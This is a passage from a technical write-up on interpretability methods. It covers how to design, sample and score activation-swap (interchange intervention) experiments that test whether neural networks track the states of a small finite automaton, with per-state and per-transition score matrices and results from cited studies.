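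*Uniform Random Sampling of Traces in Very Large Models* traces the method to Hickey and Cohen and presents it in the reverse direction, counting the ways to finish a string from each state and then drawing the symbols from first to last. *Control Improvisation* (2017) proves by induction that this version gives every string the same probability. The amount of arithmetic grows linearly with the length of the string. Counting from the start requires only one table for all target states, while counting possible endings requires a separate table for each.

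Many automata allow fewer symbols in some states than in others. Drawing valid strings uniformly from such an automaton requires the counts, even when the strings are otherwise unrestricted. *Random Words in a (Weighted) Regular Language* (2017) gives an example in which the natural logarithm of the number of valid strings grows by 0.4812 per symbol. A random walk that gives each available transition the same probability has a lower entropy rate, 0.4621, so it favours some strings over others.

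Equal chances for all strings are not always what the experimenter wants. Under the run counter's ordinary inputs, b is four times as likely as a, so the four prefixes of length 5 in state 3 have quite different frequencies:

| Prefix | Equal chances | Ordinary inputs, given state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| bbaaa | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| abaaa | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| baaaa | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| aaaaa | 0.25 | 0.04 |

If a network goes wrong after five a's in a row, its score in the cells for state 3 will be much lower with the first set of prefixes than with the second. Reweighting the cells afterwards does not correct this, because the values in the cells have changed too. The experimenter can recover a natural-frequency score by using the same sampler with probabilities in place of counts, multiplying each transition by the probability of its symbol. Rejection sampling gives these frequencies without any calculation,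 and it also works when the inputs are real text with unknown probabilities.

### Several prefixes for each state

The simplest option is one fixed *access word* per state, a string chosen once to bring the automaton there. For the run counter, the shortest are the empty string, a, aa and aaa. Fixed words make the test easy to repeat, but the length of each of these words equals its state, so a site that stores only the number of symbols read so far would pass every swap between them. Padding them to the same length gives bbb, bba, baa and aaa, which fixes this, but a site that stores the total number of a's would now pass.

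Adding prefixes such as aba, which contains two a's but ends in state 1, exposes the second fault. The prefixes for each state should differ in everything a network might store instead of the state, such as their length, their total number of a's and the position of the last b. Same-state pairs also need at least two prefixes per state, because with only one, the swap copies a run into itself.

The number of strings doubles with each extra symbol, so about half of all strings of up to 12 symbols have exactly 12. An experimenter who draws from the whole set will mostly test the longest prefixes. Drawing the length first, and then a string of that length, avoids this. The shortest length should be at least 3, because no shorter string reaches state 3, and activity at a site could otherwise reflect a prefix's short length, which by itself rules out that state. The base and source lengths should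 also vary independently, so that the swap sometimes copies activity between different positions.

Vafa and colleagues also produced varied prefixes, by taking random walks backwards through a map of Manhattan. This method suits the map because a route may begin at any intersection. Every input to the run counter begins in state 0, but a random backward walk could end in another state. The path counts prevent this by giving such endings a probability of zero.

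### Pairs that train the alignment

DAS minimizes the average loss over its training pairs, so its loss, like IIA, is a weighted sum over the cells. Under natural frequencies, only 7.8% of pairs have state 2 or state 3 on either side, so a rotation can fit the other 92.2% of pairs but not these.

Suppose a network stores the run counter's state as a two-digit binary number, with each digit on its own axis, and the experimenter lets the search swap only one axis. Swapping the ones digit gives the right answer whenever base and source have the same twos digit, which is the case for 92% of natural pairs. Swapping the twos digit gives the right answer for 72%, so training on natural pairs favours the ones digit. The resulting alignment scores 0.92 on fresh natural pairs, although it can never move the network from state 0 or 1 to state 2 or 3. On uniform pairs, each axis scores only 0.5, which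 gives the experimenter a clear reason to try a larger subspace, and swapping both axes together scores 1.

A low score in the cells for a rare state can thus mean that the network lacks the state or that the alignment never learned to find it. Training a second alignment on uniform pairs helps distinguish the two. If the scores in those cells improve on fresh prefixes, the first alignment had failed to find the state. If they don't, the network may still store the state in a form the search can't find.

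A network may also store frequent information differently from rare information. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens. Later positions occur less often because only the longer sequences reach them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a network might give more dimensions to the positions that occur most often, so their search learned how many dimensions to assign to each position.

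To build each pair, Csordás and colleagues started with the sequence that the network should produce after the swap and selected each position with a probability of one half. In the base, they replaced the tokens at the selected positions with random ones, and in the source they did the same at all other positions. The network can then produce the right sequence only by combining the two inputs correctly. With 30 possible tokens, a random replacement matches the original only one time in 30, so nearly every selected position tests whether the swap worked. When they tested variables for pairs of neighbouring tokens, they changed only one token at a time, because larger changes would have replaced most of the stored sequence and made the task artificially easy.

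Some variables would hardly vary unless the inputs were balanced. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a task in which a network checks whether vectors of random numbers are equal. Two random vectors are almost never equal, so the researchers generated inputs that made each equality hold half the time. In a second task, they chose the pairs so that half of the swaps changed the output.

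*Programmable Semantic Interventions* measured how much the pairing itself affects the score. The language model Gemma-2-2B answered four-option multiple-choice questions, and the variable was the position of the correct option. The experiment trained a subspace at layer 17 on different sets of pairs and always scored it on the benchmark's own pairs. The first three rows below use the same 108 base prompts, and the training target was the model's own distribution over the four answers.

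| Training pairs | IIA (%) |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's pairs | 89.94 |
| The same prompts, with the sources shuffled among the bases | 89.87 |
| Sources drawn from the 108 base prompts | 84.24 |
| Random pairs from all 383 eligible prompts | 90.84 |

Shuffling the sources made almost no difference when the target was the model's own distribution. When the target was the correct counterfactual answer, shuffling had a slightly larger effect, lowering the score from 91.40 to 90.06. Limiting the choice of sources lowered the score much more, but drawing random pairs from a larger pool made up for the drop.

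These results come from one variable at one site in a language model, but they support using many different prefixes per state. They provide less evidence about frequencies, because shuffling changes which base each source is paired with but not how often each source appears. The four answer positions also probably differ less in frequency than the run counter's states, so a study of an automaton cannot assume that natural-frequency training pairs would work equally well.

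The scoring pairs in this benchmark fall into three families, in which base and source differ in the position of the answer (50 pairs), in the option symbols (35) or in both (37). The official score weights the three families equally. A DAS alignment, trained with the same number of updates as the new method, scored 100%, 89.5% and 85.6% on the three families, which average to 91.7%. Weighting all pairs equally would give 92.6%.

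Which of two methods scores higher can also depend on these weights. Training on the model's full distribution gave a higher average than training on its top answer, 90.2% against 88.6%. But in the family where both things change, training on the top answer scored higher, 84.7% against 79.3%. On a similar test with the three families equally weighted, doing nothing scores 33.3%, as expected if it passes the family in which the position stays the same and fails the other two.

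### Flexible alignments and held-out pairs

DAS limits the alignment to a rotation, which causal abstraction does not require. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this limit, almost any algorithm that solves a task can align perfectly with any network that solves it. The main conditions are that no two inputs produce the same activity at any layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activity that would lead to it.

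This can happen with the run counter. Suppose a network with random internal weights produces different activity after each prefix. A sufficiently flexible map can identify the prefix from that activity and encode the corresponding automaton state in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the map's inverse can turn the new combination of coordinates into activity that makes the network give the predicted output. The map then does the counting, and the network only has to produce distinct activity for each input and be able to produce each output.

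Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and trained them the way DAS trains its rotation. On the equality task, these maps reached an IIA of more than 80% in networks with random weights. In a second task, Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The maps reached 100% in untrained models. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, while linear maps' scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

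Flexible maps also make it harder to choose between hypotheses. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compute a logical formula with one of two equivalent algorithms. At the layer trained to follow that algorithm, linear maps scored close to 1 for it and about 0.75 for the other. When the maps were reversible networks, the two scores were almost the same.

Using only rotations can also miss variables, because a network may store them in a form that no rotation can isolate. The smallest networks of Csordás and colleagues store all tokens along the same directions, with a different order of magnitude for each position in the sequence. A network with 64 hidden units repeated 97% of sequences correctly, but swaps of linear subspaces succeeded 0% of the time. An intervention designed for this encoding, which replaces a token's vector at the scale of its position, succeeded 87% of the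 time. In networks with 1,024 units, the linear swaps always worked.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. A small recurrent network trained on an automaton is more like the networks of Csordás and colleagues, so if a rotation fails there, that is weaker evidence that the state is missing. Their example also suggests a compromise, which is to use a non-linear intervention with a fixed form and few adjustable parts. Such an intervention is much less able than a general-purpose map to perform the network's computation itself.

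Testing on fresh data can reveal part of what a flexible map has memorized. One hypothesis about the equality task is that the network stores the first vector. For this hypothesis, the reversible networks scored at most 55% when trained on 1.28 million swaps, even on the training set. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, they scored above 99% on those 1,000, so they could memorize a small sample.

Results also depend on what is held out of training. In their main experiment with sentences, Sutter and colleagues kept every test sentence out of the training set but allowed the same names in the training and test sets. When they used different names for training and testing, the map no longer worked on the untrained model. On the trained model, it still scored 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well.

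For an automaton, the closest equivalent is to test on prefixes that the alignment has never seen. This checks whether the map can read the state from unfamiliar activity. The map may also have learned separately what to write for each combination of base state and source state. A random split of the string pairs does not expose this, because all 16 combinations appear in both halves, so the experimenter should also hold out whole state pairs.

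For the run counter, one way to hold out swaps is to exclude from training all those between states 0 and 2 and between states 1 and 3, in both directions. Training still includes every state as a base and as a source, so the alignment can learn how the network represents each one. If the site carries the state, the held-out swaps should also work, because the predicted output does not depend on the replaced base state. The 12 ordered pairs of distinct states divide into three such groups of four, by the number of steps from the base state to the source state when counting past 3 returns to 0. Three training runs, each leaving out one group, therefore give a held-out score for every pair. Leaving out an entire state would test more than the hypothesis covers, since the automaton does not specify how the network's activity for state 3 should relate to its activity for the other states.

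A flexible map can still pass both tests if the map itself has learned the automaton's rule. This could plausibly happen with the run counter, whose state depends only on the last three symbols once the prefix has at least that many. A useful control is to train the same kind of map on the same pairs for a copy of the network with random weights. If that map also scores well on the held-out prefixes and state pairs, the trained network's high score is little evidence that training produced the automaton.

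## Scores broken down by source state and base state

Suppose one network has only three of the run counter's four states, while another has all four but keeps some information about state 3 outside the site. Both can score 0.992 under natural-frequency sampling and 0.75 under uniform state pairs, but their swaps fail in different cells of the pair matrix.

### Filling in the matrix

In the matrices below, each row is a base state and each column is a source state. With 100 swaps per cell, the run counter needs 1,600 swaps. The standard error is then at most 0.05 for a cell and 0.025 for the average of a row or column.

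Each off-diagonal cell needs a distinguishing continuation. Under the state readout, the empty continuation is enough. Under the alarm readout, the experimenter can use the continuation aa and record the output at the swap, after the first a and after the second a. The number of times the alarm sounds equals the state at the swap. From state 1, for example, it sounds only after the second a. A swap succeeds if all three outputs match the prediction. With these continuations, an idle site in an accurate network scores 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else under both readouts.

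### Failing columns and failing rows

If the site does not hold a source state, or the network does not read that state from the site, copying it in fails from every base and the whole column fails. This is the matrix for the network whose count stops at 2:

| Base state | Source 0 | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
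| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal cell helps locate the fault. Here it fails because the network outputs 2 after aaa even without a swap. If it passed while the rest of the column failed, the network would be using information about state 3 from somewhere other than the site. The site might still hold a copy that later layers do not use, but the matrix cannot show whether it does.

A row fails when information about the base state reaches the output without passing through the site. Suppose a network stores the count at the site but also checks the latest symbol directly, and outputs 0 whenever that symbol is b. In base state 0 the latest symbol is b, so no swap can change the answer:

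| Base state | Source 0 | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Repeating the test with the continuation a helps identify the route. The latest symbol is then a in every run, so the check no longer applies and row 0 passes. A row that still failed would suggest the network also uses earlier symbols of the base prefix.

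### Two states with one code

Suppose the site holds the same activity in states 2 and 3. A flag outside the site records whether the state is 3, and the network consults it only when the site indicates "2 or 3". The network answers every ordinary input correctly, but some swaps fail:

| Base state | Source 0 | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
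| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Swaps between states 2 and 3 fail in both directions because the two states share a code, so swapping them changes nothing at the site. The shared code also limits scores in the other rows. From base state 0, sources 2 and 3 put identical activity into the same run, so the network must give the same output after both. The automaton predicts different outputs, so at most one of the two swaps can match its prediction. If two states share a code exactly, their two scores in any row therefore add up to at most 1.

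Scores for other bases can check the usual reading of a failing block. If swaps between states 2 and 3 fail in both directions but both states transfer perfectly into bases 0 and 1, their codes cannot be identical. The network might instead give them similar codes and rely on a second copy of the state whenever the two copies are close.

The test also needs the right continuation. After an a, states 2 and 3 both lead to output 3, so the failing block disappears.

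### When the two directions of a swap differ

In the last matrix, copying state 0 into a run in state 3 works, but copying state 3 into a run in state 0 does not. An idle site in an accurate network cannot produce this difference. Its matrix is symmetric because whether a pair is uninformative does not depend on which prefix is the base.

The difference can come from how a network combines two copies of the state. Suppose one copy is at the site, another is outside it, and the network outputs the larger of the two. Swaps can then raise the count but never lower it:

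| Base state | Source 0 | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The site represents all four states equally well, but someone who looked only at column averages would conclude that it represents state 3 perfectly and state 0 badly.

The two directions of a swap can also give different results because a swap creates a combination of activity that neither original run contains. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped activity between versions of a language model before and after fine-tuning. In one case, activity from layer 12 of the fine-tuned version moved the original version's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned version scored only −0.04. The reverse swap only partly restored the fine-tuned version's score at layers 6 to 12. The paper attributes the overshoot to the combination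 itself.

A third possibility is that the swap copies more than the state. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, warns that replacing a whole activity vector may transfer several properties at once. For the run counter, a source has just read a b if it is in state 0 and an a if it is in any other state. If the site also records the latest symbol, swaps between state 0 and any other state change that record too.

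Averaging the scores for the two directions would hide all of this. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) scores each direction separately, comparing how far the output has moved from the base's output with how far it still is from the source's.

### The state the network behaves as if it were in

A failed swap also produces an answer, and that answer helps explain the failure. For each swap, the experimenter can record which automaton state would have given the network's outputs. When the source is in state 3 and the base is in state 0, 1 or 2, swaps fail in all three of these networks, but with different results:

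| Network | Base 0 | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count stops at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| States 2 and 3 share a code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Idle site | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

When the base state is 2, all three networks behave as if they were in state 2, so this base state cannot distinguish the faults. Base states 0 and 1 distinguish the idle site from the other two, and base state 3 distinguishes those two from each other.

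The *matrix of wrong answers* groups the swaps by source state and lists how often the network behaved as if it were in each state. It needs an extra column for outputs that match no state. Suppose one network merges states 1 and 2 and guesses evenly between them, while in another, half of the swaps from those states damage the activity. Both get half of the swaps from states 1 and 2 right and all others right:

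| Fault | Source state | As 0 | As 1 | As 2 | As 3 | No state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Merged | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Damaged | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

This matrix averages over base states, so it is best to also keep one for each base state. If state pairs are uniformly distributed, an idle site would give 0.25 in each of the first four columns, which looks like random guessing even though the network follows the base exactly.

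Assigning swaps to the last column requires a rule. *Test, then Route* (2026), which tests how language models follow conditional rules, counts a change between answers A and B only if the model still gives them a combined probability of at least 0.30, so a swap that wrecks the output does not count. This rule does not help if the network can output only the four state labels, because their probabilities always add up to 1. Successive outputs can still reveal the damage. For example, if the network outputs 2 at the swap and 1 after it reads another *a*, no single state is consistent with both outputs.

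#### Merged states in trained networks

In the closest published case, Zhang and Li (2026, *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*) trained networks to track a running product of permutations. In one task, the state is one of 60 reachable arrangements of five objects, and each input rearranges them. For part of their training, six recurrent networks tracked the positions of two objects but not the other three. This divides the 60 states into 20 classes of three, and the networks named the exact state about a third of the time.

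An accuracy of one third could also come from damaged states, so Zhang and Li examined the wrong answers. They recorded only which permutation turned the true state into the predicted one, which avoided a full matrix of 3,600 cells. They then compared the distribution of these permutations with an even spread over the other members of the true state's class. The total variation distance between the two was at most 0.149 during these stages of training, compared with at least 0.6 for the next-best way of grouping the states. The errors therefore fell mostly within the correct class.

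They then swapped activity between runs during these stages. When they copied only the directions that distinguish the 20 classes (three directions in four of the networks, seven in the other two), later predictions followed the source's class 90.0% to 99.9% of the time. When they copied all the other directions instead, predictions stayed in the base's class 89.1% to 99.9% of the time. This means that little information about the class bypassed the chosen directions. Scoring the same swaps on exact states would probably have given a score of about a third, which would have hidden the fact that the networks reliably carried a coarser state.

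Transformers trained on a smaller version, with 12 states in three classes of four, also merged states. In one transformer, the predicted class was right 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time.

#### Wrong answers that identify what moved

Wrong answers can also show which part of the state a site holds. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied language models trained to track permutations, each of which is either even or odd. In one type of model, replacing intermediate activity specifically produced answers with the wrong parity, as the paper had predicted for models that compute parity separately. A run counter that stores its state in binary would behave similarly. If the source is in state 3 (binary 11) and the base is in state 0 (binary 00), copying only the ones digit from source to base gives state 1 (binary 01).

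A wrong answer sometimes shows that the hypothesis names the wrong variable. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. When they copied activity from a run on (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), successful swaps made the model answer 3. The copied activity held the position of the larger number, which was first in the source. If it had held the number itself, the model would have answered 60.

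The experimenter should choose pairs for which competing explanations predict different outputs. For the run counter with base state 0, source state 2 and the continuation a, a site that carries the state should give 3, an idle site gives 1, and a site that copies the source's finished answer gives 2. With an empty continuation, a site that carries the state and one that copies the answer would both give 2, so the test could not distinguish them.

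*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tested a language model on 1,994 swaps for which the source's output, the base's output and the predicted output all differed. The model gave the predicted output in 1,969 swaps and the source's output in 12. In a simpler design with only two possible values, the model appeared to follow the source in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run. But the predicted output always equalled the source's output in that design, so the result could not distinguish carrying a variable from copying the source's output.

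Matches can also arise by coincidence. The swaps in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* changed only 13 answers, yet 24 answers matched the source's final answer, so at least 11 of the matches were answers that the swap did not change. The record should therefore also include the base's original answer.

### Means and minimums

Studying many layers or networks usually requires reducing each matrix to one or two numbers. The mean weighted by natural frequency is the score under natural-frequency sampling, and the unweighted mean over states is the score under uniform sampling of state pairs. The minimum is the lowest column or row average.

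| Network | Natural mean | Plain mean | Lowest source state | Lowest base state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle site | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Count stops at 2 | 0.992 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Checks the latest symbol | 0.84 | 0.813 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| States 2 and 3 share a code | 0.992 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Outputs the larger copy | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two means rank the faulty networks differently. The network that checks the latest symbol has the highest plain mean among them, but its fault affects base state 0, which accounts for 80% of ordinary positions. Its natural mean is therefore well below that of the network whose count stops at 2.

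Only the minimum distinguishes the second network from the fourth. An idle site gets a column average of 0.25 because it passes only the diagonal cell, one of the four in the column. An average of 0 means that the diagonal cell failed as well, so the network gives the wrong answer in that state even without a swap. The experimenter needs both the row minimum and the column minimum, since a fault can show up in one and not the other. Even together, they do not show how many states fail. The network that outputs the larger copy has the same two minimums as an idle site, although it handles every upward swap correctly.

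Small samples bias this minimum downwards, as they do the minimum across control groups. If the true score is 0.9 for each of four states, the lowest of four measured scores averages about 0.83 with 20 independent swaps per state and 0.89 with 500. A first report on an automaton can reasonably include the plain mean and both minimums, plus the natural mean if the claim concerns ordinary inputs.

The same problem arises with a *probe*, a classifier trained to read the state from a network's activity. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents to steer hidden automata and used probes to test whether their networks encoded the automaton's state. Because the agents visited some states more often than others, Allchin reported a recovery score, which rescales accuracy just as the idle-site correction rescales IIA, but with the share of the most common state in place of u.

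Allchin also reported balanced accuracy, which weights all states equally. For the run counter, suppose a probe identifies states 0 and 1 perfectly but labels states 2 and 3 as 1. Its accuracy is 0.96 and its recovery is 0.8, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. Recovery corrects for the frequency of the most common state but still gives little weight to rare ones.

### Evidence from probes

Probing experiments suggest that some automaton states overlap in a network's activity even when its predictions are nearly perfect. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in three formal languages and counted a prediction as correct if the automaton allowed the predicted symbol.

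| Language | Automaton states | Best accuracy | Mean accuracy | States in the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDP-1 | 3 | 98.3% | 73.6% | Intermixed |
| LDP-1 | 2 | 100% | 98.6% | Linearly separable |
| LDP-2 | 3 | 100% | 98.9% | Linearly separable |

The probe projected the outputs of all attention and feedforward sublayers at a position onto two dimensions and classified the state from the result. For RDP-1, a non-linear probe did not reach perfect accuracy either. The number of states cannot explain the difference, since LDP-2 also has three states.

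Li and Cotterell's theory offers an explanation. They prove that transformers with fixed numerical precision, soft attention over earlier positions only, and no information about positions can recognize exactly those languages whose smallest automaton never returns to a state after leaving it. The automata for LDP-1 and LDP-2 meet this condition, but the one for RDP-1 does not.

The run counter does not meet this condition either, because reading a `b` returns it to state 0. The theorem therefore rules out the alarm readout for such a transformer when strings can have any length. In a related experiment, transformers trained to recognize strings ending in `b` saw strings of up to 40 symbols in training and reached at most 64.8% accuracy on strings of 41 to 500 symbols, while a recurrent network reached 100%. A transformer with position information may do better, and one without it may still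 learn the run counter for a limited range of lengths. But overlapping states are plausible in either case, so the matrix is worth checking for shared codes.

These probing results do not show what would happen after a swap. If two states leave truly indistinguishable activity, no swap of that activity can transfer the difference, so their columns should show the pattern of a shared code. The RDP-1 result makes such overlap plausible but does not establish it, because an imperfect probe may miss a distinction that the network uses. Li and Cotterell also report no accuracy for individual states, so a swap test would be needed to determine which of the three overlap. For LDP-1 and LDP-2, clean separation shows that the information is somewhere in the activity, but the network may not use it at any particular site.

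*Markovian Circuit Tracing* shows that a successful probe can be weak evidence. Its transformers learned to predict symbols from a random process with four hidden states, and a linear probe estimated the probability of each state from their activations. When the symbols revealed most about the state, the probe's average error was 0.029 on trained networks and 0.032 on an untrained one. With less revealing symbols, the two errors were almost equal.

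The swaps in the same work did have an effect. With the most revealing symbols, copying activity from a different state changed the output distribution 27 times as much as copying from the same state. With the least revealing symbols, the ratio was only three, and both changes were tiny. These figures are averages over the off-diagonal and diagonal cells, and they measure how much the output changed, not whether it changed to the distribution predicted for the new state. A second test replaced the activity with the average for a chosen state and compared the output with the exact prediction for that state. With the most revealing symbols, this reduced the error from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the average for a wrong state raised it to 0.938.

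Neither this work nor Zhang and Li's gives a separate swap score for each combination of source and base state. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* used at most 48 input pairs per trained network, which would leave an average of at most three for each of the 16 combinations.

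## Scores broken down by transition

If the experimenter reads the output immediately after a swap, the predicted output is λ(q_s), which does not involve the transition function δ. A site passes this test if it holds the state in a form that the output can use. The network has to read another symbol before the experimenter can see whether it also updates the state correctly.

Suppose a network implements the run counter correctly, except that a fourth consecutive a takes it back to state 0 instead of leaving it in state 3. It makes mistakes at only about 0.16% of ordinary positions. If no prefix ends in more than three a's, every cell of its pair matrix is 1 with an empty continuation. With the continuation a, every swap from source state 3 fails, because the automaton stays in state 3 while the network goes to 0.

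An immediate readout is least informative when the site is close to the output. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked the language models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count records scattered through about 10,000 tokens of text. They copied final-layer activity at the answer position from one prompt into another with a different count. The models then gave the first prompt's count in 90% to 100% of cases, whether or not they had first reasoned in writing. This shows that activity at the site determines the answer, but not how the models count.

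### The transition table test

The transition table test gives a separate score to each combination of source state q and next symbol x:

1. Choose a source prefix that ends in q and a base prefix that ends in a different state.
2. Copy the source's activity at the site into the base run.
3. Let the network read x.
4. Identify the resulting state with distinguishing continuations, and count a success if it is δ(q, x).

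With the state readout, the output after x already identifies the state. With the alarm readout, the experimenter adds aa after x and counts the alarms from x onwards, as for the pair matrix.

The run counter has eight cells. A transition's natural frequency is the frequency of its state times the probability of its symbol, so reading a in state 2 has a frequency of 0.032 × 0.2 = 0.0064. The last three columns are scores under the state readout, averaged equally over the three other base states:

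| Source state | Symbol | Next state | Natural frequency | Count stops at 2 | Fourth a returns to 0 | Idle site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | b | 0 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 2 | 0.032 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | b | 0 | 0.128 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 3 | 0.0064 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 0.0256 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | a | 3 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | b | 0 | 0.0064 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

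The network that returns to 0 scores 0.998 with natural cell weights and 0.875 with equal weights. You can identify the missing rule from the table but not from either average.

An idle site passes all four b cells, because b leads to state 0 from every base state. These cells still matter, since a network could fail to reset from state 3, but a pass means little unless the swap took effect. To check this, the experimenter can run the same swap twice, first with an empty continuation and then with x. The *conditional transition score* is the share of swaps with the right output on the first run that also have the right output on the second. An idle site never gives the right output on the first run when base and source differ, so it has no conditional score. Under the alarm readout, the first run needs the continuation aa instead of the empty one to identify the copied state.

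### Finding the transition at fault

The network whose count stops at 2 fails two cells, but only one of its transitions is at fault. It reaches state 2 correctly, then fails to move to state 3 when it reads *a*. It therefore has no state 3 to reach, so the cell for reading *a* in state 3 also fails and has no conditional score.

This fault makes more cells fail under the alarm readout. The network never sounds the alarm, so all four a cells fail. For source state 0, the network reads aaa in total and should sound the alarm only at the end. That alarm depends on the transitions from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, so the failure alone does not show which of them is broken. For source state 2, the alarm should sound after the first a, so no later transition can be responsible. It is therefore best to start with the cells that need the shortest identifying continuations. Even then, the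 other cells remain undecided here, because state 2 can be identified only through the broken transition.

With longer continuations and the state readout, the experimenter can look for the first wrong output. Suppose state 2 is the source and the continuation is aaab:

| | At the swap | a | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Network that returns to 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

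The network makes its first error when it reads `a` in state 3 and outputs 0. The next output, 1, is also wrong, but it is the correct successor of 0, so it is not a second fault. After the final `b`, the output is correct again. Scoring only the last output would therefore count this swap as a success, while counting wrong outputs would record two faults. Comparing each output with the automaton's move from the network's previous output records the one actual fault.

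Even then, the swap itself may cause the error. To check, the experimenter should let the network reach q by reading ordinary input and then give it x. If it makes the same mistake, the network has not learned the transition. If it fails only after a swap, the site may hold enough information to produce the current output but not enough for the next update, or the copied activity may conflict with the rest of the base run.

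### Errors over long continuations

A continuation of ten symbols tests ten transitions at once. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.95, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Shan and colleagues use the same calculation to explain why step-by-step counting gets worse on long texts. With N steps and a per-step error rate of γ, the accuracy is (1 − γ)^N, which is close to 1 − Nγ when Nγ is small. With ten steps and a 5% error rate, the approximation already gives 0.50 instead of 0.60.

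If the experimenter scores only the last output, the result also depends on the automaton. A two-state automaton that tracks whether the number of ones is even or odd gives the right final answer after any even number of errors, which raises the score from 0.60, when all outputs count, to 0.67. The run counter recovers whenever it reads b correctly. With symbols at their natural frequencies and the same 5% error rate, its last output is right about 94% of the time, even excluding cases where two errors happen to cancel out.

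It is hard to infer each transition's error rate from the overall score. A score of 0.60 over ten steps could come from a 5% error rate on every transition, or from one transition that always fails and appears in 40% of the continuations.

Errors can also depend on how many steps came before. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of transformers that write out the state after each symbol, trained a network on sequences of up to 20 symbols. Its accuracy was 0.99 at length 20, 0.868 at length 22, 0.527 at length 23 and 0.088 at length 25. If every step had the same independent error rate, 0.99 at length 20 would imply about 0.988 at length 25. The drop shows that the network's updates failed beyond the lengths it had seen, rather than having a small error rate on each transition. A transition table should therefore include swaps at early and late positions, because an average over positions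 could hide this failure.

### Coverage from automata testing

Software testers face a similar problem when they have a specification in the form of an automaton and a device whose internal workings they cannot see. They want a finite set of input strings that would reveal any difference. The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed in the 1970s, constructs such a set. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe its ingredients:

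- A *state cover* C contains at least one access word for each reachable state, and it includes the empty string. The run counter's four shortest access words (the empty string, a, aa and aaa) are enough.
- A *characterisation set* W contains *separating words*, which are distinguishing continuations for every pair of inequivalent states. The alarm readout needs the empty string, a and aa.

Appending each possible next symbol to each string in C gives a *transition cover*, which uses each transition at least once. The basic test suite consists of every string in C and in the transition cover, each followed by each word in W. If the tester records the output after every symbol, many of these strings are redundant because they are prefixes of others. For the alarm readout, five strings are enough: aaaaaa, baa, abaa, aabaa and aaabaa.

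If a deterministic automaton has at most four states and gives the right outputs on these five strings, it gives the right outputs on every string. If the device may have up to k more states than the specification, the suite must allow up to k + 1 arbitrary symbols between the state cover and the separating words. For the run counter with the alarm readout, this takes 5 × 2^k strings, or 5,120 for ten extra states and about 5.2 million for twenty.

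The limit on the number of states is essential because, for any finite test suite, some machine passes every test but differs from the specification (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026, *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*). For example, an eight-state automaton could copy the run counter until it had read seven a's in a row and then switch the alarm off. It would pass the five strings, because none is longer than six symbols, but it would fail the suite for four extra states.

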